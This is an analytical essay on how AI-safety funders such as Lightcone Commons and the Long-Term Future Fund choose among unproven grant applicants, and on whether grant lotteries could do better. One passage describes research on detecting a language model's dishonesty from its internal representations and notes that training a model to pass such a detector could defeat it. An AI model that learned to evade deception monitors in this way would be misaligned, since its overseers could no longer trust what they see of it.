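Lightcone Commons tries to get several opinions on each application without making people apply to several funders. It uses the S-Process, a method developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors. The name is short for "Simulation Process", because donors can simulate many ways of delegating their money (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

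1. Staff read each application when it arrives, rate it from one to five stars and tag it by subject.
2. Each evaluator lists projects in the order they would fund them, and marks how much each should get before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.
3. Each donor makes a similar list, which can contain evaluators as well as projects. A donor might follow one evaluator's choices for the first $500,000 and then divide the rest between two.
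4. Software allocates the money according to these lists. Where several donors want to fund the same thing, they split the bill in proportion to how much each is giving away.
5. The donors look at the result and can change their lists or budgets, which gives the others a chance to respond. The round ends when all of them approve, and they then have two months to pay.

Suppose one donor is giving away $3 million and another $1 million, and both want to fund a $40,000 stipend. The first pays $30,000 and the second $10,000. If the first donor thinks only half the stipend is worthwhile, they split the first $20,000 in the same ratio, $15,000 to $5,000, and the second donor pays the other $20,000 alone. This makes donors much less tempted to hold back in the hope that somebody else will pay.

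Nobody can veto a grant, so an unusual applicant needs to convince only one evaluator who has money to give. A committee that averages its members' scores might turn the same person down. The drawback is that the most optimistic evaluator decides, and sometimes that evaluator will be optimistic because they have missed something.

The S-Process has also had trouble with volume. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has evaluated for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, described its 2026 round in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). Evaluators were supposed to spend 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes each. Mowshowitz spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still thought the process was "clearly breaking down". Lightcone Commons no longer expects evaluators to look at every application, and they can stick to the subjects they know. It asks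 new evaluators for at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and 20 to 30 in each later round.

This makes the job manageable, but evaluators could easily overlook small applications from unknown people. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that donors direct through them (the platform takes another 3%). An evaluator who recommends $1 million in grants earns $20,000 whether the money goes to two organisations or thirty individuals, even though the thirty take much longer to assess.

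The process is also slow for applicants who need the money for rent. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, with recommendations due around 23 October and payment up to a month later. Anyone who applied a day late would wait until January. Habryka hopes to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, which would cut the average wait to two or three weeks.

Donors can give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If one of them pays an applicant $10,000 and the next round also approves the project, the first $10,000 of the round's grant goes back into that person's budget. If the round doesn't approve it, the budget usually stays $10,000 smaller, so the person has a reason to choose carefully. The first round had little money for these grants, but Habryka eventually wants most successful applicants to get at least part of their funding within two weeks.

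### What AI-written applications change

Chatbots make it easy to write a plausible application, so funders might expect more applications and learn less from each one. The clearest report of this comes from outside AI safety. The Robertson Trust, a Scottish foundation, stopped accepting most new applications for its Large Grants in May 2026. Its *Relaunching our Large Grants* (2026) lists a sustained rise in demand, more AI-generated applications, lower quality and a falling success rate. The trust cleared its backlog during the pause and reopened in September with a short first stage, which lets it turn applicants away before either side has spent much time. But it gave no figures for AI-generated applications and didn't say how much of the extra demand they caused.

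The evidence within AI safety is indirect. Staff at Lightcone Commons attach a score from Pangram, software that detects AI-written text, to every application. They evidently think evaluators should know about such text, but the score doesn't show how common it is or whether weaker applicants are more likely to use it. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), about a blogger's grant programme that covers many fields, reports 654 applications and 42 grants. It says that a few applicants had "LLM psychosis", meaning delusions that a chatbot had encouraged. It also says the programme turned down some good ideas because it couldn't evaluate them in enough depth, which suggests that evaluators can be short of time even when a funder answers every applicant.

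Application numbers often rise for reasons other than AI. Applications to the LTFF roughly doubled in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November. The further rise in early 2023 followed the collapse of FTX, which sent people looking for new funders. In 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals from organisations that help people into high-impact careers. It had estimated a 25% chance of getting more than 40 proposals and received almost 500. It didn't attribute this to AI, and it concluded that it had underestimated both the size and the quality of the field.

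AI also helps the people who read applications. Mowshowitz found that better tools, including AI ones, made the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round easier, but not enough to keep up with the volume. Lightcone Commons gives its evaluators AI tools and a generous allowance for using them.

The loss of information is probably the more serious problem for funders of beginners. Coefficient Giving wanted evidence that applicants had thought critically and in reasonable detail about their plans, and a 250-word proposal used to provide some. A chatbot can now write a detailed plan with sensible caveats for someone who has barely thought about it. An established researcher's papers can make up for a weak proposal, but a beginner may have little else to offer. Funders can still learn from an interview or a follow-up question, but these take staff time that a 15-minute form is meant to save.

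## Choosing among applicants with little to show

A good plan is weak evidence about the applicant, so funders also look for something the applicant has already done, such as a small research result, strong performance on a course or a successful career in another field. Without this, a funder may accept a recommendation from someone it trusts. Applicants whom funders call unproven usually have no published safety research, but they still need other evidence of ability.

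### From the form to the decision

LTFF managers first desk-rejected applications that were clearly irrelevant, as one from a homeless shelter would be, or clearly below the funding bar. They turned down about a quarter of applications this way from January 2022 to April 2023, judging by the acceptance rates with and without desk rejections that Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published in *April 2023*. In the next 11 months, according to Zhang and colleagues, managers desk-rejected 153 of 825 applications, or 19%. Newcomers to the field are probably most at risk of desk rejection, because a manager who finds an application confusing won't call to ask what the applicant meant.

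The chair assigned each remaining application to one manager, who read it in detail. The manager could also interview the applicant, read their earlier work, contact their references or ask an outside expert. The manager then wrote a short summary of the application and scored it. Each application got about three hours, so few applicants can have received every check.

Expert advice can settle doubts that a manager can't, but getting it is a lot of work for a small grant. Before giving $17,000 towards independent research on the security of new biotechnology, Linchuan Zhang asked an academic in the field for frank feedback, then checked the academic's reasoning with a researcher outside academia. Both liked the idea and thought the applicant was right for it. Zhang was still uncomfortable relying on them so heavily.

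Other funders have used similar steps. Open Philanthropy told applicants to its capacity-building team that it would, by default, share their applications with its staff and selected external advisers. In its career programme, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name) sometimes added a brief video interview.

At the LTFF, an application passed if its average score cleared the threshold. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) explained in a public question session that this lets an excited minority get a grant approved, provided nobody else is strongly against it. With a threshold of 2.5, an application scored 5, 2 and 1 passes with an average of 2.67 because one manager is enthusiastic. An application with three scores of 2.4 fails, although every manager thinks it is nearly good enough.

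The managers deliberately leaned towards funding when one of them was very excited and the others were neutral, because they thought one person's excitement was a better sign of a very successful grant than everyone's mild approval. Zhang and colleagues describe a vote on a $99,330 grant to a small nonprofit that maintains websites for newcomers to AI safety. The manager in charge strongly supported the grant. Two others examined it in detail and weren't convinced that it met the bar, but it passed.

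This rule should help an unusual beginner who impresses one evaluator. But by 2023 most applications had only one evaluator, so if that person was unimpressed, a colleague who might have been excited was unlikely to see the application.

### What funders ask to see

The LTFF, Coefficient Giving and BlueDot have published criteria for individuals. The table compares them, using BlueDot's criteria for its larger Career Transition Grants.

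| | LTFF | Coefficient Giving | BlueDot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | skills for the proposed work or study | skills that could lead to a substantial contribution | concrete recent action, or strong work in another field |
| Interest | strong interest in a priority area | deep engagement with questions about catastrophic risk | a credible link between the work and reducing catastrophic risk |
| Plan | potential to improve the long-term future | critical and reasonably detailed thought | a serious hypothesis and a way to test it |
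| Need for money | not listed | no other sufficient funding, or only with significant restrictions | the grant would improve the timing, focus, ambition or chances of the transition |

The LTFF accepted several kinds of evidence that an applicant had the necessary skills, such as past experience, credentials or "a particularly remarkable application". Its legal team had asked for the published criteria, and the fund later said that parts of them were a compromise with other people at the charity that housed it. Fund managers probably didn't use the criteria as a checklist.

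Coefficient Giving put more weight on how applicants thought. It accepted that a plan might be uncertain or even unlikely to work, but wanted applicants to have considered which careers the plan could open up and how those careers could reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Applicants had two statements of 250 words each to show this.

BlueDot Impact wants "evidence that you are already moving" and says an intention to enter the field isn't enough. Research, writing, policy work, organising and professional achievements can all count. Applicants don't need to have taken a BlueDot course, and those without a work sample may still apply if they explain what other evidence BlueDot should use.

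These criteria favour different people. Someone with a demanding job who has spent a year reading about AI safety might do well on deep engagement but badly on recent action. A programmer who has built a small safety test but thought little about where it leads might do the reverse. BlueDot's approach is probably harder to satisfy with a chatbot, because running a reading group or completing a project leaves evidence that an evaluator can check.

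BlueDot is also less strict about need. Coefficient sometimes turned down promising applicants who had found equivalent support elsewhere. BlueDot will consider someone who could make the transition without a grant, as long as the money would improve the transition. This makes it easier to fund strong people, but BlueDot risks paying for things that would have happened anyway.

An applicant's location can matter more than any of this. Coefficient's programme was open to people in any country, but BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including India and China.

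Applicants who are unproven in AI safety can still have achievements in other fields, as did all four past recipients whom Coefficient Giving profiles. None of the profiles mentions earlier AI safety research. Before their grants, one recipient was a software engineer at Microsoft who had completed a BlueDot course, and another had co-founded a start-up that made computational biology tools. One was finishing a master's degree in data science at Harvard, and one had specialised in constitutional law. Coefficient presumably profiled them because they did well, so they may be stronger than its typical recipient.

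Impressive credentials weren't enough. By 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund had turned down experienced professionals and a professor with tens of thousands of citations, largely because their plans seemed designed for some purpose other than improving the long-term future. One manager said in the fund's question session that, apart from obvious misfits, most rejections were for projects that wouldn't be valuable enough even if they went well. Less often, the fund rejected an application because the evidence that the applicant could do the work was weak. The manager's example was a project that needed exceptional execution, from someone with no track record in the area and no references "that I trust to be calibrated", meaning referees whose praise was a reliable guide.

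This is awkward for beginners, because choosing a worthwhile problem is one of the skills they are trying to learn. The LTFF sometimes made allowances for this. In 2023 it gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 towards nine months of a master's degree at Stanford. Some managers doubted Mukobi's proposed research directions, but didn't think this was critical for a grant meant to build skills. Mukobi had perfect undergraduate grades, had done difficult alignment internships and had started and led Stanford's AI alignment group. The managers thought Mukobi was better than the median MATS graduate at finding a direction and working without being pushed, but would probably get less mentoring.

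Other managers were less willing to overlook a poor project. One opposed funding people on talent alone, arguing that low-quality work lowers the standard of a field and attracts more low-quality work. This worry is reasonable for independent research grants, because other people may read and imitate the results, but it applies much less to someone who plans to spend six months working through textbooks.

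### Joseph Bloom's result, ranking and reference

Thomas Larsen's notes on two early 2023 decisions to award grants show how a manager weighed this kind of evidence. They are among 15 longer write-ups in the report by Bergal and colleagues, which covers 327 grants. Other applicants with similar evidence may have been rejected, but the fund published only fictionalised summaries of rejected applications.

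Bloom's application, which led to the $50,000 grant in February 2023, included an early research result. He had studied a small decision transformer in a simple simulated environment. This type of neural network chooses actions by predicting the next item in a sequence of past events. He had found some of the circuits, or groups of connected components, behind the model's behaviour, and directions in its internal representations that seemed to correspond to preferences. Larsen thought the write-up was solid and learned something from it about what reinforcement learning might produce inside a network.

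This was the nearest thing to a sample of the work the grant would pay for. It showed that Bloom could run this kind of experiment and explain what he had found. It couldn't show that the approach would work on larger models, and Larsen noted that this would first require a better understanding of the circuits that do the optimising. It was also only one result. Applicants are less likely to include early experiments that failed, so a funder who sees one good result from each applicant will tend to overestimate how often they get good results.

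Larsen also had a reference who ranked Bloom among the top three participants in ARENA, a course that teaches the programming and machine learning used in safety research. Participants work on similar material, so a ranking compares them more directly than their CVs do. It is good evidence of technical skill and of how fast someone learns. But course exercises usually have known solutions, and a person who solves them quickly may still struggle with a problem that nobody has solved. A high rank also means more in a large, strong class than in a small, weak one.

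The same reference described Bloom as very motivated and "agentic", meaning that he took the initiative. Initiative matters a lot for someone who will have no supervisor, and the reference, who had seen him on the course, could judge it better than Larsen could from a form. But a course has a timetable, teachers and classmates, so his behaviour there was an imperfect guide to how he would manage alone.

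Two of Larsen's three pieces of evidence, the ranking and the description of Bloom's character, came through the same reference. If that person had been too generous, both would have been wrong. This was less worrying because Larsen judged the third, the research result, directly.

### Four people with a project the evaluator doubted

In March 2023 the LTFF gave $167,480 to Kaarel Hänni, Kay Kozaronek, Walter Laurito and Georgios Kaklamanos, who wanted six more months to continue a project they had begun together at MATS. The project built on *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, a paper by Collin Burns and colleagues about finding a language model's internal representation of whether a statement is true. Finding this representation could reveal when the model's answers were dishonest.

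The method uses pairs of opposite statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". It searches the model's internal activity for a direction that assigns each statement a probability, with the constraint that the two probabilities add up to one:

**P(q) + P(not q) = 1**

Many features of a sentence could satisfy this constraint without having anything to do with truth. The team proposed to examine two statements at once, which adds constraints. For instance, the probability that both are true can't be higher than the probability of either one alone. They also wanted to combine the method with research on how a network's components work.

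Larsen considered separately whether success would help with alignment and how likely the team was to succeed. Larsen doubted that this work would contribute much to a full solution, though it might improve monitoring slightly. A company could use a detector to learn that its model was deceptive. But if the company then trained the model to pass the detector, Larsen expected the detector to fail and the underlying problem to remain. The finding would still have some value if it led the company to stop before building something more capable.

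The team had done reasonable work at MATS, including starting to replicate Burns's paper, but their application wasn't very specific. Larsen thought their best ideas were reasonable things to try but didn't "seem amazing". He was also concerned that none of the four had an established research record. They had published several papers, though, which is far more than most people would expect of an "unproven" team.

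Strong references from Burns and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had mentored at MATS, made Larsen much more enthusiastic. Burns was unusually well placed to judge whether the team understood the method. He might also have favored people who wanted to extend his work, so a second opinion helped.

But the references couldn't resolve Larsen's main doubt, because a capable team can spend six months improving a method that turns out not to matter. In the earlier formula, the references raised the chance of success, p, but did little to raise the value of the project. Larsen wanted to give the team a chance and see how it did, so some of the expected benefit presumably came from learning whether to support the team again.

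The team cost about $42,000 a person, less than Bloom for the same six months, but the whole grant cost more than three times as much as his. To choose the team on price, a manager would have had to think that funding the four together was a better use of the money than funding three separate people like Bloom. Larsen didn't make this comparison in the notes. It would have been difficult, because Larsen thought Bloom had the stronger project, while the team had the better-known referees.

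### What tipped borderline applications

The Long-Term Future Fund's August 2023 post on marginal grants lists what would change Zhang's mind about a typical borderline applicant. More signs of dedication, a stronger record in a relevant area or indications of exceptional talent would help. Dishonesty or a tendency to take risky action without consulting others would count against the applicant. Zhang also considered rumours of bad conduct that weren't serious enough for the effective altruism movement's community health team to investigate.

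Zhang's examples of borderline applicants include people working under a fairly prominent researcher who is excited about their project. If the fund's managers and advisers didn't share that excitement, even an applicant with a well-known mentor might be only borderline.

In November 2023 the fund described ten fictionalised applications, each based on one to three real ones that it had narrowly rejected because it was short of money. Half came from people who wanted to enter the field or do research outside a job.

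| Proposal | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Six months to move into technical AI safety | seven years as a software engineer at prominent companies; helped run a local effective altruism group | $50,000 |
| Six months exploring AI policy in Washington | some policy experience; a degree from a top US university | $40,000 |
| Nine months of research on lie detectors for language models | two workshop papers, one of them placed in the top three of a competition; a fairly successful earlier grant | $50,000 |
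| A year of independent alignment research | several well-received posts | $130,000 |
| Four months of research on AI and social norms | a recent master's degree in AI from Cambridge; research fellowships | $7,000 |

All of these people had something to show. On paper, the lie-detector applicant had at least as much evidence as Bloom, and wanted the same amount of money to cover nine months rather than Bloom's six. The fund said the applicant's earlier grant had gone fairly well, but its results weren't in the top 5% of grantees' results from the previous year. Once someone has had a grant, managers can compare their results with those of other grantees, and may prefer a newcomer whose potential is unknown to someone whose results were only decent.

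The software engineer would have been a typical recipient at other times. Zhang and colleagues reported that the fund had lowered its bar since November 2023, so it would now narrowly accept applications like those it had just rejected. The amount requested could also decide whether an application succeeded, and the fund fairly regularly offered applicants less than they had asked for.

The Long-Term Future Fund's examples from autumn 2024 include both narrow acceptances and narrow rejections, but the fund didn't say which were which. A reader reasonably complained about this in the comments, since the verdicts would have shown what decided each case. One applicant wanted $40,000 for eight months of research on how groups with different interests form coalitions over AI policy. The applicant had produced more than 50 long interviews on emerging technology, led technical research teams and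 built up student groups, and respected researchers would mentor the project. Another applicant, who had papers at major machine learning venues, wanted $60,000 for six months of research on deception in language models. Both applications were close to the threshold for funding, which suggests that a beginner could partly make up for a lack of papers with organising experience, a good mentor and a smaller budget.

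### How many applications succeed

The LTFF's acceptance rate fell by about half between its two reporting periods.

| Funder and period | All applications | Excluding desk rejections |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF, January 2022 to April 2023 | 37.4% | 50.0% |
| LTFF, May 2023 to March 2024 | 19.3% (159 of 825) | 23.7% (159 of 672) |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 6.4% (42 of 654) | – |

The fall was mainly due to the higher bar. Managers also believed they were receiving more spam, but that can't explain most of it, because the rate fell from 50.0% to 23.7% even when desk rejections are excluded. Managers were turning down a much larger share of the applications they had evaluated properly.

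Even the LTFF's own figures differ. Bergal's totals for the year to March 2023, 263 grants from 878 applications, give an acceptance rate of 30%, well below the 37.4% for a slightly longer period. The higher figure may exclude applications that were withdrawn, referred elsewhere or still undecided. Both rates cover organisations, doctoral students and established researchers as well as beginners, and people without a track record probably did worse than average.

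The ACX Grants figure is even less useful to someone entering AI safety. Astral Codex Ten funded several AI projects, but also work on genetically engineered corn, flesh-eating parasites, kidney donation and African cities. Most of its applicants weren't trying to enter AI safety, and many of the winners were raising money for organisations.

A low acceptance rate also doesn't mean that a funder has high standards, because the rate depends on who applies. The FTX Future Fund accepted roughly 4% of applications in 2022, but the LTFF's managers thought its bar was, if anything, substantially lower than theirs in 2023. It had attracted a very different set of applicants. A well-publicised programme with an easy form can reject nearly everyone and still fund people whom a more obscure programme would turn down.

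### The advantage of being known

In August 2023 the former manager Rebecca Kagan commented on Bergal's post that LTFF managers relied heavily on their personal networks and other people's impressions, so they were much more likely to fund applicants already known to them. She said the fund found it easy to support effective altruists and rationalists (members of an online community interested in clear reasoning and the dangers of AI) but was much less likely to notice promising strangers. She thought this problem was common in effective altruist organisations but particularly severe at the LTFF, where managers had so little time.

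Kagan left the fund because of other commitments after FTX collapsed. Kagan had also become sceptical of how the fund moved money, mainly within existing social circles and with relatively little supervision, and this was a reason not to return.

Some of the fund's statements fit this account. A manager said they recommended one of the $30,000 research grants from spring 2019 because the research seemed promising and because they learned a lot about AI safety in every conversation with the applicant (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). The second reason could not have applied to a stranger with the same ideas. In 2023 someone at the fund said that almost all its grantees were closely involved with effective altruism or related communities.

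In its November 2020 round, the Long-Term Future Fund received many applications from people who weren't very engaged with the existing community. These applications didn't meet the fund's standard for a grant, though one manager found some of the projects novel and wanted to fund more people like them.

This doesn't prove that the managers were unfair. Most people who wanted to work on AI safety in those years had probably met others who did, and outsiders may have submitted weaker projects. A proper test would compare known and unknown applicants with similar evidence, but the published acceptance rates don't separate the two groups.

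The argument for relying on references is that, for someone without papers, a trusted reference may be the best evidence available. In the 2020 session Habryka argued that the fund was well suited to assessing individuals because its managers had wide networks and could quickly gather good references on people without a track record. A referee who has worked with someone for three months knows how they respond when an experiment fails. A manager who knows the referee can more easily tell whether they rarely call people "excellent" or say it out of politeness.

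References can matter even for established researchers. When Habryka recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a highly mathematical approach to alignment, he had read relatively little of the central work and hadn't found anyone who could explain it simply. He relied on positive references and on Kosoy's contributions to other discussions.

Fund managers can also learn of problems through their networks. Zhang has written about applications that looked good at first but that the fund turned down, often because of surprising private information. A manager who knew nobody in the field might have funded them. But the applicant may never hear the information and so can't correct it if it is wrong.

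These are good arguments for asking people who have seen an applicant work, but they don't justify preferring applicants whom a manager has met. Asking referees also doesn't help applicants who have no suitable one. Bloom had a referee because he had taken part in ARENA, and the four-person team had been through MATS. Someone who has studied alone in a city without an AI safety group may be just as able but have nobody whose judgement a manager trusts. They need a grant to produce the first evidence of their ability, which a manager would need to see before funding them.

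Very small grants are one way to try out applicants with little to show. The LTFF gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent computing power for a study of whether models trained to follow instructions on one kind of task would also do so on others. Clymer had worked on communications and on attracting people to AI safety, but had never done a technical project in the field. According to Zhang and colleagues, the fund liked the proposal because it was cheap and manageable and addressed an obvious difficulty. A funder can risk $1,500 on a stranger much more easily than it can pay six months' rent, and the stranger then has a project to show to others.

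Familiarity can also create conflicts of interest. One of the 2025 ACX grants went to a company run by a personal friend of the programme's organiser. The friend had also long helped to evaluate applications, so the organiser funded the company together with an outside donor. The programme turned down other good ideas because the conflicts were too complicated, so knowing the funder doesn't always help. Jonas Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, recalled one early case in which the LTFF might not have handled a conflict well, and said it had since improved its policies.

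The full-time managers Kagan wanted would have time to call the referees and read the code of applicants they didn't know, which would make the process fairer to outsiders. These extra checks would lead to better grants only if they helped managers predict who would succeed.

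## How well evaluators predict success, and the case for drawing lots

To find out whether closer evaluation picks better people, a funder would have to score all its applicants, follow both those it funded and those it rejected for years, and check whether the high scorers did better. The closest studies in AI safety do only part of this. One tests whether experts agree about research proposals, and another compares people's applications with their mentors' later ratings.

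### Do experts agree about safety proposals?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models judge safety research proposals the way experienced researchers do. The test required reliable human judgements, which were hard to get.

The study started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted each one, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, and four of them read each proposal. They scored alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

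Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, they agreed 49% of the time. Discussion seems to have raised agreement only where the first researcher felt strongly confident, from 59% to 68%, and those cases made up less than a fifth of the comparisons.

The final test used the 92 clearest pairs, in which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Scores from researchers outside that discussion supported the same choice an estimated 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% for the 50 pairs in which a single outside researcher had scored both proposals.

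The 77% figure is how often experts agree when one of them sees a large difference and is sure of it. Funders spend most of their effort on borderline applications, where the 53% figure is probably a better guide.

The researchers in *TASTE* had 90 minutes to read fifteen proposals and an hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. A reader objected on the forum LessWrong that this wasn't enough for a considered opinion. More time would have fixed some of the disagreements. In 17% of them someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and another 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of making progress. An LTFF manager with three hours for an application would still face these differences in expectations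 and priorities.

The AI models did worse. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, and almost all the others scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's choices by up to 25 percentage points. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little. Still, funders have no good reason yet to let a model choose between proposals.

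Even perfect agreement wouldn't have proved the experts right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. The proposals also had no applicants, so the experts couldn't judge the people who would do the work. A capable beginner may drop a bad plan within a month, and a weaker one may fail even with a good plan. Someone who wants to spend six months studying a textbook may have no research proposal to judge.

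### What an application says about the person

The best evidence about people comes from an unsigned analysis of selection at MATS (2026), a mentored research programme whose graduates often applied to the LTFF. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort and about 120 got offers. Mentors hadn't yet rated that cohort, so one section of the analysis, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, uses the three previous cohorts. It compares what reviewers knew about each person at the start with mentors' later ratings of that person's skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission.

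Information from the applications explained 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the first of these cohorts (57 people), 34% in the second (67) and 26% in the third (55). A statistical model fitted to so few people usually predicts less well for new applicants, so the higher figures may be inflated.

The programme's coding test did particularly badly. It predicted admission fairly well, but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the people admitted. MATS also tried a test of "research taste", in which applicants assessed an imaginary research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors put 47% of the people with the top grade on their lists, compared with 12% of those with the bottom grade. This shows only that the test agrees with mentors' choices, as those people's performance is still unknown. Another 24 people, whom the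 programme marked as having cheated with AI tools, averaged the same score as the top group, so a funder using this kind of exercise couldn't rely on the score alone.

According to the analysis, evaluators can tell from an application who is unlikely to succeed, but ranking applicants within the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

### Why accepted applicants make scores look useless

MATS has mentor ratings only for the people it admitted, which may partly explain why the coding test failed to predict those ratings. Someone admitted with a poor coding score probably had another strength, such as an impressive paper, and may do just as well as a better coder without one. Coding scores then seem to make no difference among those admitted, even if better coders would do better across the whole pool of applicants. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight, but the evidence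 for this is weaker than a correlation of zero suggests.

Accepted applicants also tend to have similar scores, so the scores explain less of the variation in their success. Suppose that evaluators' scores explain 25% of the variation in later success among all applicants, and that a fund accepts the top fifth, about the LTFF's rate in 2023–24. If scores and success both follow a bell curve, the scores explain only about 7% of the variation among the people accepted. The evaluators' judgement is equally good in both cases, but a study of recipients leaves out the people they were right to reject.

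The opposite mistake is also possible. In summer 2026 MATS gave each applicant for empirical research an overall score. When an applicant ranked by at least one mentor is paired at random with one ranked by none, the ranked applicant has the higher score 82% of the time. But MATS had used the score to decide who could approach mentors, so low scorers had almost no chance of being ranked. Among applicants who passed that stage, the figure falls to 68%. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* treats this second comparison as the fairer test.

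### Health grants and Nigerian businesses

Researchers have much more data on scientific grants. Danielle Li and Leila Agha's 2015 paper *Big names or big ideas* followed more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with review scores one standard deviation worse (a common measure of how widely scores are spread) produced on average 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The link held after Li and Agha accounted for each scientist's earlier publications, grants and institution, so the reviewers apparently noticed something that wasn't on the CV.

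In 2016 Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed 102,740 of these grants, those with percentile scores of 20 or better, and concluded that the scores were poor at separating productive grants from unproductive ones. This is consistent with Li and Agha's finding, because grants with better scores do better on average, but individual grants vary so much that the score is a weak predictor of how any one of them will turn out. A fund that makes hundreds of grants can benefit from a small difference in averages, but a manager deciding between two similar applicants is still mostly guessing. Both studies covered only funded grants, so they probably understate the reviewers' ability to predict success.

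Elizabeth Pier and colleagues looked instead at whether reviewers agree with each other. For a paper published in 2018, they recreated the NIH's review process and had 43 reviewers rate and criticise 25 applications, with several reviewers on each. The NIH had eventually funded all 25, some of them after revision. Two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of two different applications. The reviewers couldn't agree on which good applications were better, but they might have agreed easily about bad ones.

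NIH applicants are mostly established scientists, so a business-plan competition may be a better comparison for people attempting something new. David McKenzie and Dario Sansone's 2019 paper, *Predicting entrepreneurial success is hard*, studied more than 2,000 entrants to a Nigerian government competition that paid winners almost $50,000 each on average. The judges' scores didn't correlate with whether a business survived, or with its staff numbers, sales or profits three years later. A few facts about the entrants, such as their age, ability and line of business, were somewhat predictive. Machine learning did no better than simple formulas, and no method predicted much. The sample included people who hadn't won, so the narrow range of winners' scores can't fully explain the lack of correlation, although the entrants had already passed an early cut.

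The Nigerian judges scored plans, and LTFF managers could also call a referee or read an applicant's code. But these studies give little reason to expect evaluators to rank reasonable beginners correctly. Rejecting clearly unsuitable applicants looks much easier. If that is all evaluators can do reliably, a funder could reject those applicants and draw lots among the rest.

### How the British Academy draws lots

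The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has done this since 2022 for research grants of up to £10,000. It calls the method partial randomisation, and others call it a partial lottery. The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grants Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes how it works:

1. Experts check whether the proposal is interesting and of good quality, whether the applicant's past record suggests they can do it, and whether the method, timetable and costs are reasonable. They don't have to rank the applications.
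2. Applications that fall short go no further. The Academy can tell those applicants which part was weak.
3. Every application that passes goes into a random draw for the money available.
4. Someone who passes but loses the draw can submit the same proposal once more without changing it. It has to pass the check again.

The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that about 60% of applicants pass. A few months earlier, the Academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, had put the share at about half.

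The clearest result of the lottery so far is that more people apply. The Academy received about 600 applications a round before the lottery and more than 1,100 in the latest round it had reported by April 2025. Some of that growth might have happened anyway. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation … change the characteristics of applicants?* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowship programmes and estimated that the lottery brought in about 500 extra applicants a year.

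Awards also went to a wider range of people. Shah told Times Higher Education (*Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, 2025) that non-white researchers' share of applications had risen from 25% to 35%, and their share of awards from 19% to 34%. He hadn't expected the lottery to change who applied. The Academy's figures from April 2025 suggest that the change in applicants explains much of the change in awards. Researchers of Asian heritage went from 13% to 19% of applications and from 11% to 17% of awards, so their share of awards remained slightly below their share of applications. A fair draw would produce such a gap only by chance, so any part of it that wasn't chance would have to come from the quality check.

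None of these results show whether the lottery funds better or worse research. The grants can last two years, and the Academy said in 2025 that it needed more time to find out. It has extended the trial to 2028.

### Would a lottery suit grants to beginners?

A lottery may not save evaluators much time in total, even though that is the usual argument for one, because experts still read every application. If a round attracts 1,100 applications instead of 600, reviewers have to spend 45% less time on each one to keep the workload the same. The Leverhulme Trust, which helps pay for the British Academy's grants, says the burden on reviewers has fallen, but neither organisation has published how many hours reviewers spend.

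A lottery also has to save more than the lost information is worth. Suppose 100 applicants have passed a basic check, ten of them would go on to do valuable work, and the fund has $1.3 million. A lottery could award 43 grants of $30,000 and would fund about four of the ten on average. If the fund spends another $1,000 evaluating each applicant more closely, it can afford only 40 grants. The closer evaluation is worthwhile if it raises the success rate among recipients from 10% to at least about 10.8%.

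Picking the best 40 of 100 applicants instead of a random 40 raises their average score by about one standard deviation, which in Li and Agha's data was associated with around 15% more citations. Citations are only a rough stand-in for valuable work, but if they are any guide, someone evaluating beginners would need to be only slightly more than half as good as an NIH panel to justify the extra $1,000. Hiring an evaluator no better than the Nigerian judges would waste the money.

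The case for a lottery is much stronger when grants are very small. If the average grant is $3,200, as in BlueDot's Rapid Grants, the same $1,000 evaluation would have to raise the success rate from 10% to nearly 18%. No study described here suggests that evaluators can do that, so a quick check followed by a draw would probably be better. A funder with enough money for everyone who passes the quick check doesn't need the draw.

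Lotteries are least attractive when a few exceptional people account for most of the value. If one of the 100 applicants is outstanding, the draw above has a 57% chance of missing them. Evaluators who can't rank ordinary applicants may still recognise an exceptional one. Some funders therefore accept the strongest applications outright, reject the weakest and draw lots only in the middle, where a manager's judgement helps least. This would fit the LTFF's belief that one manager's strong enthusiasm was a good sign, and it would still save managers hours on borderline cases.

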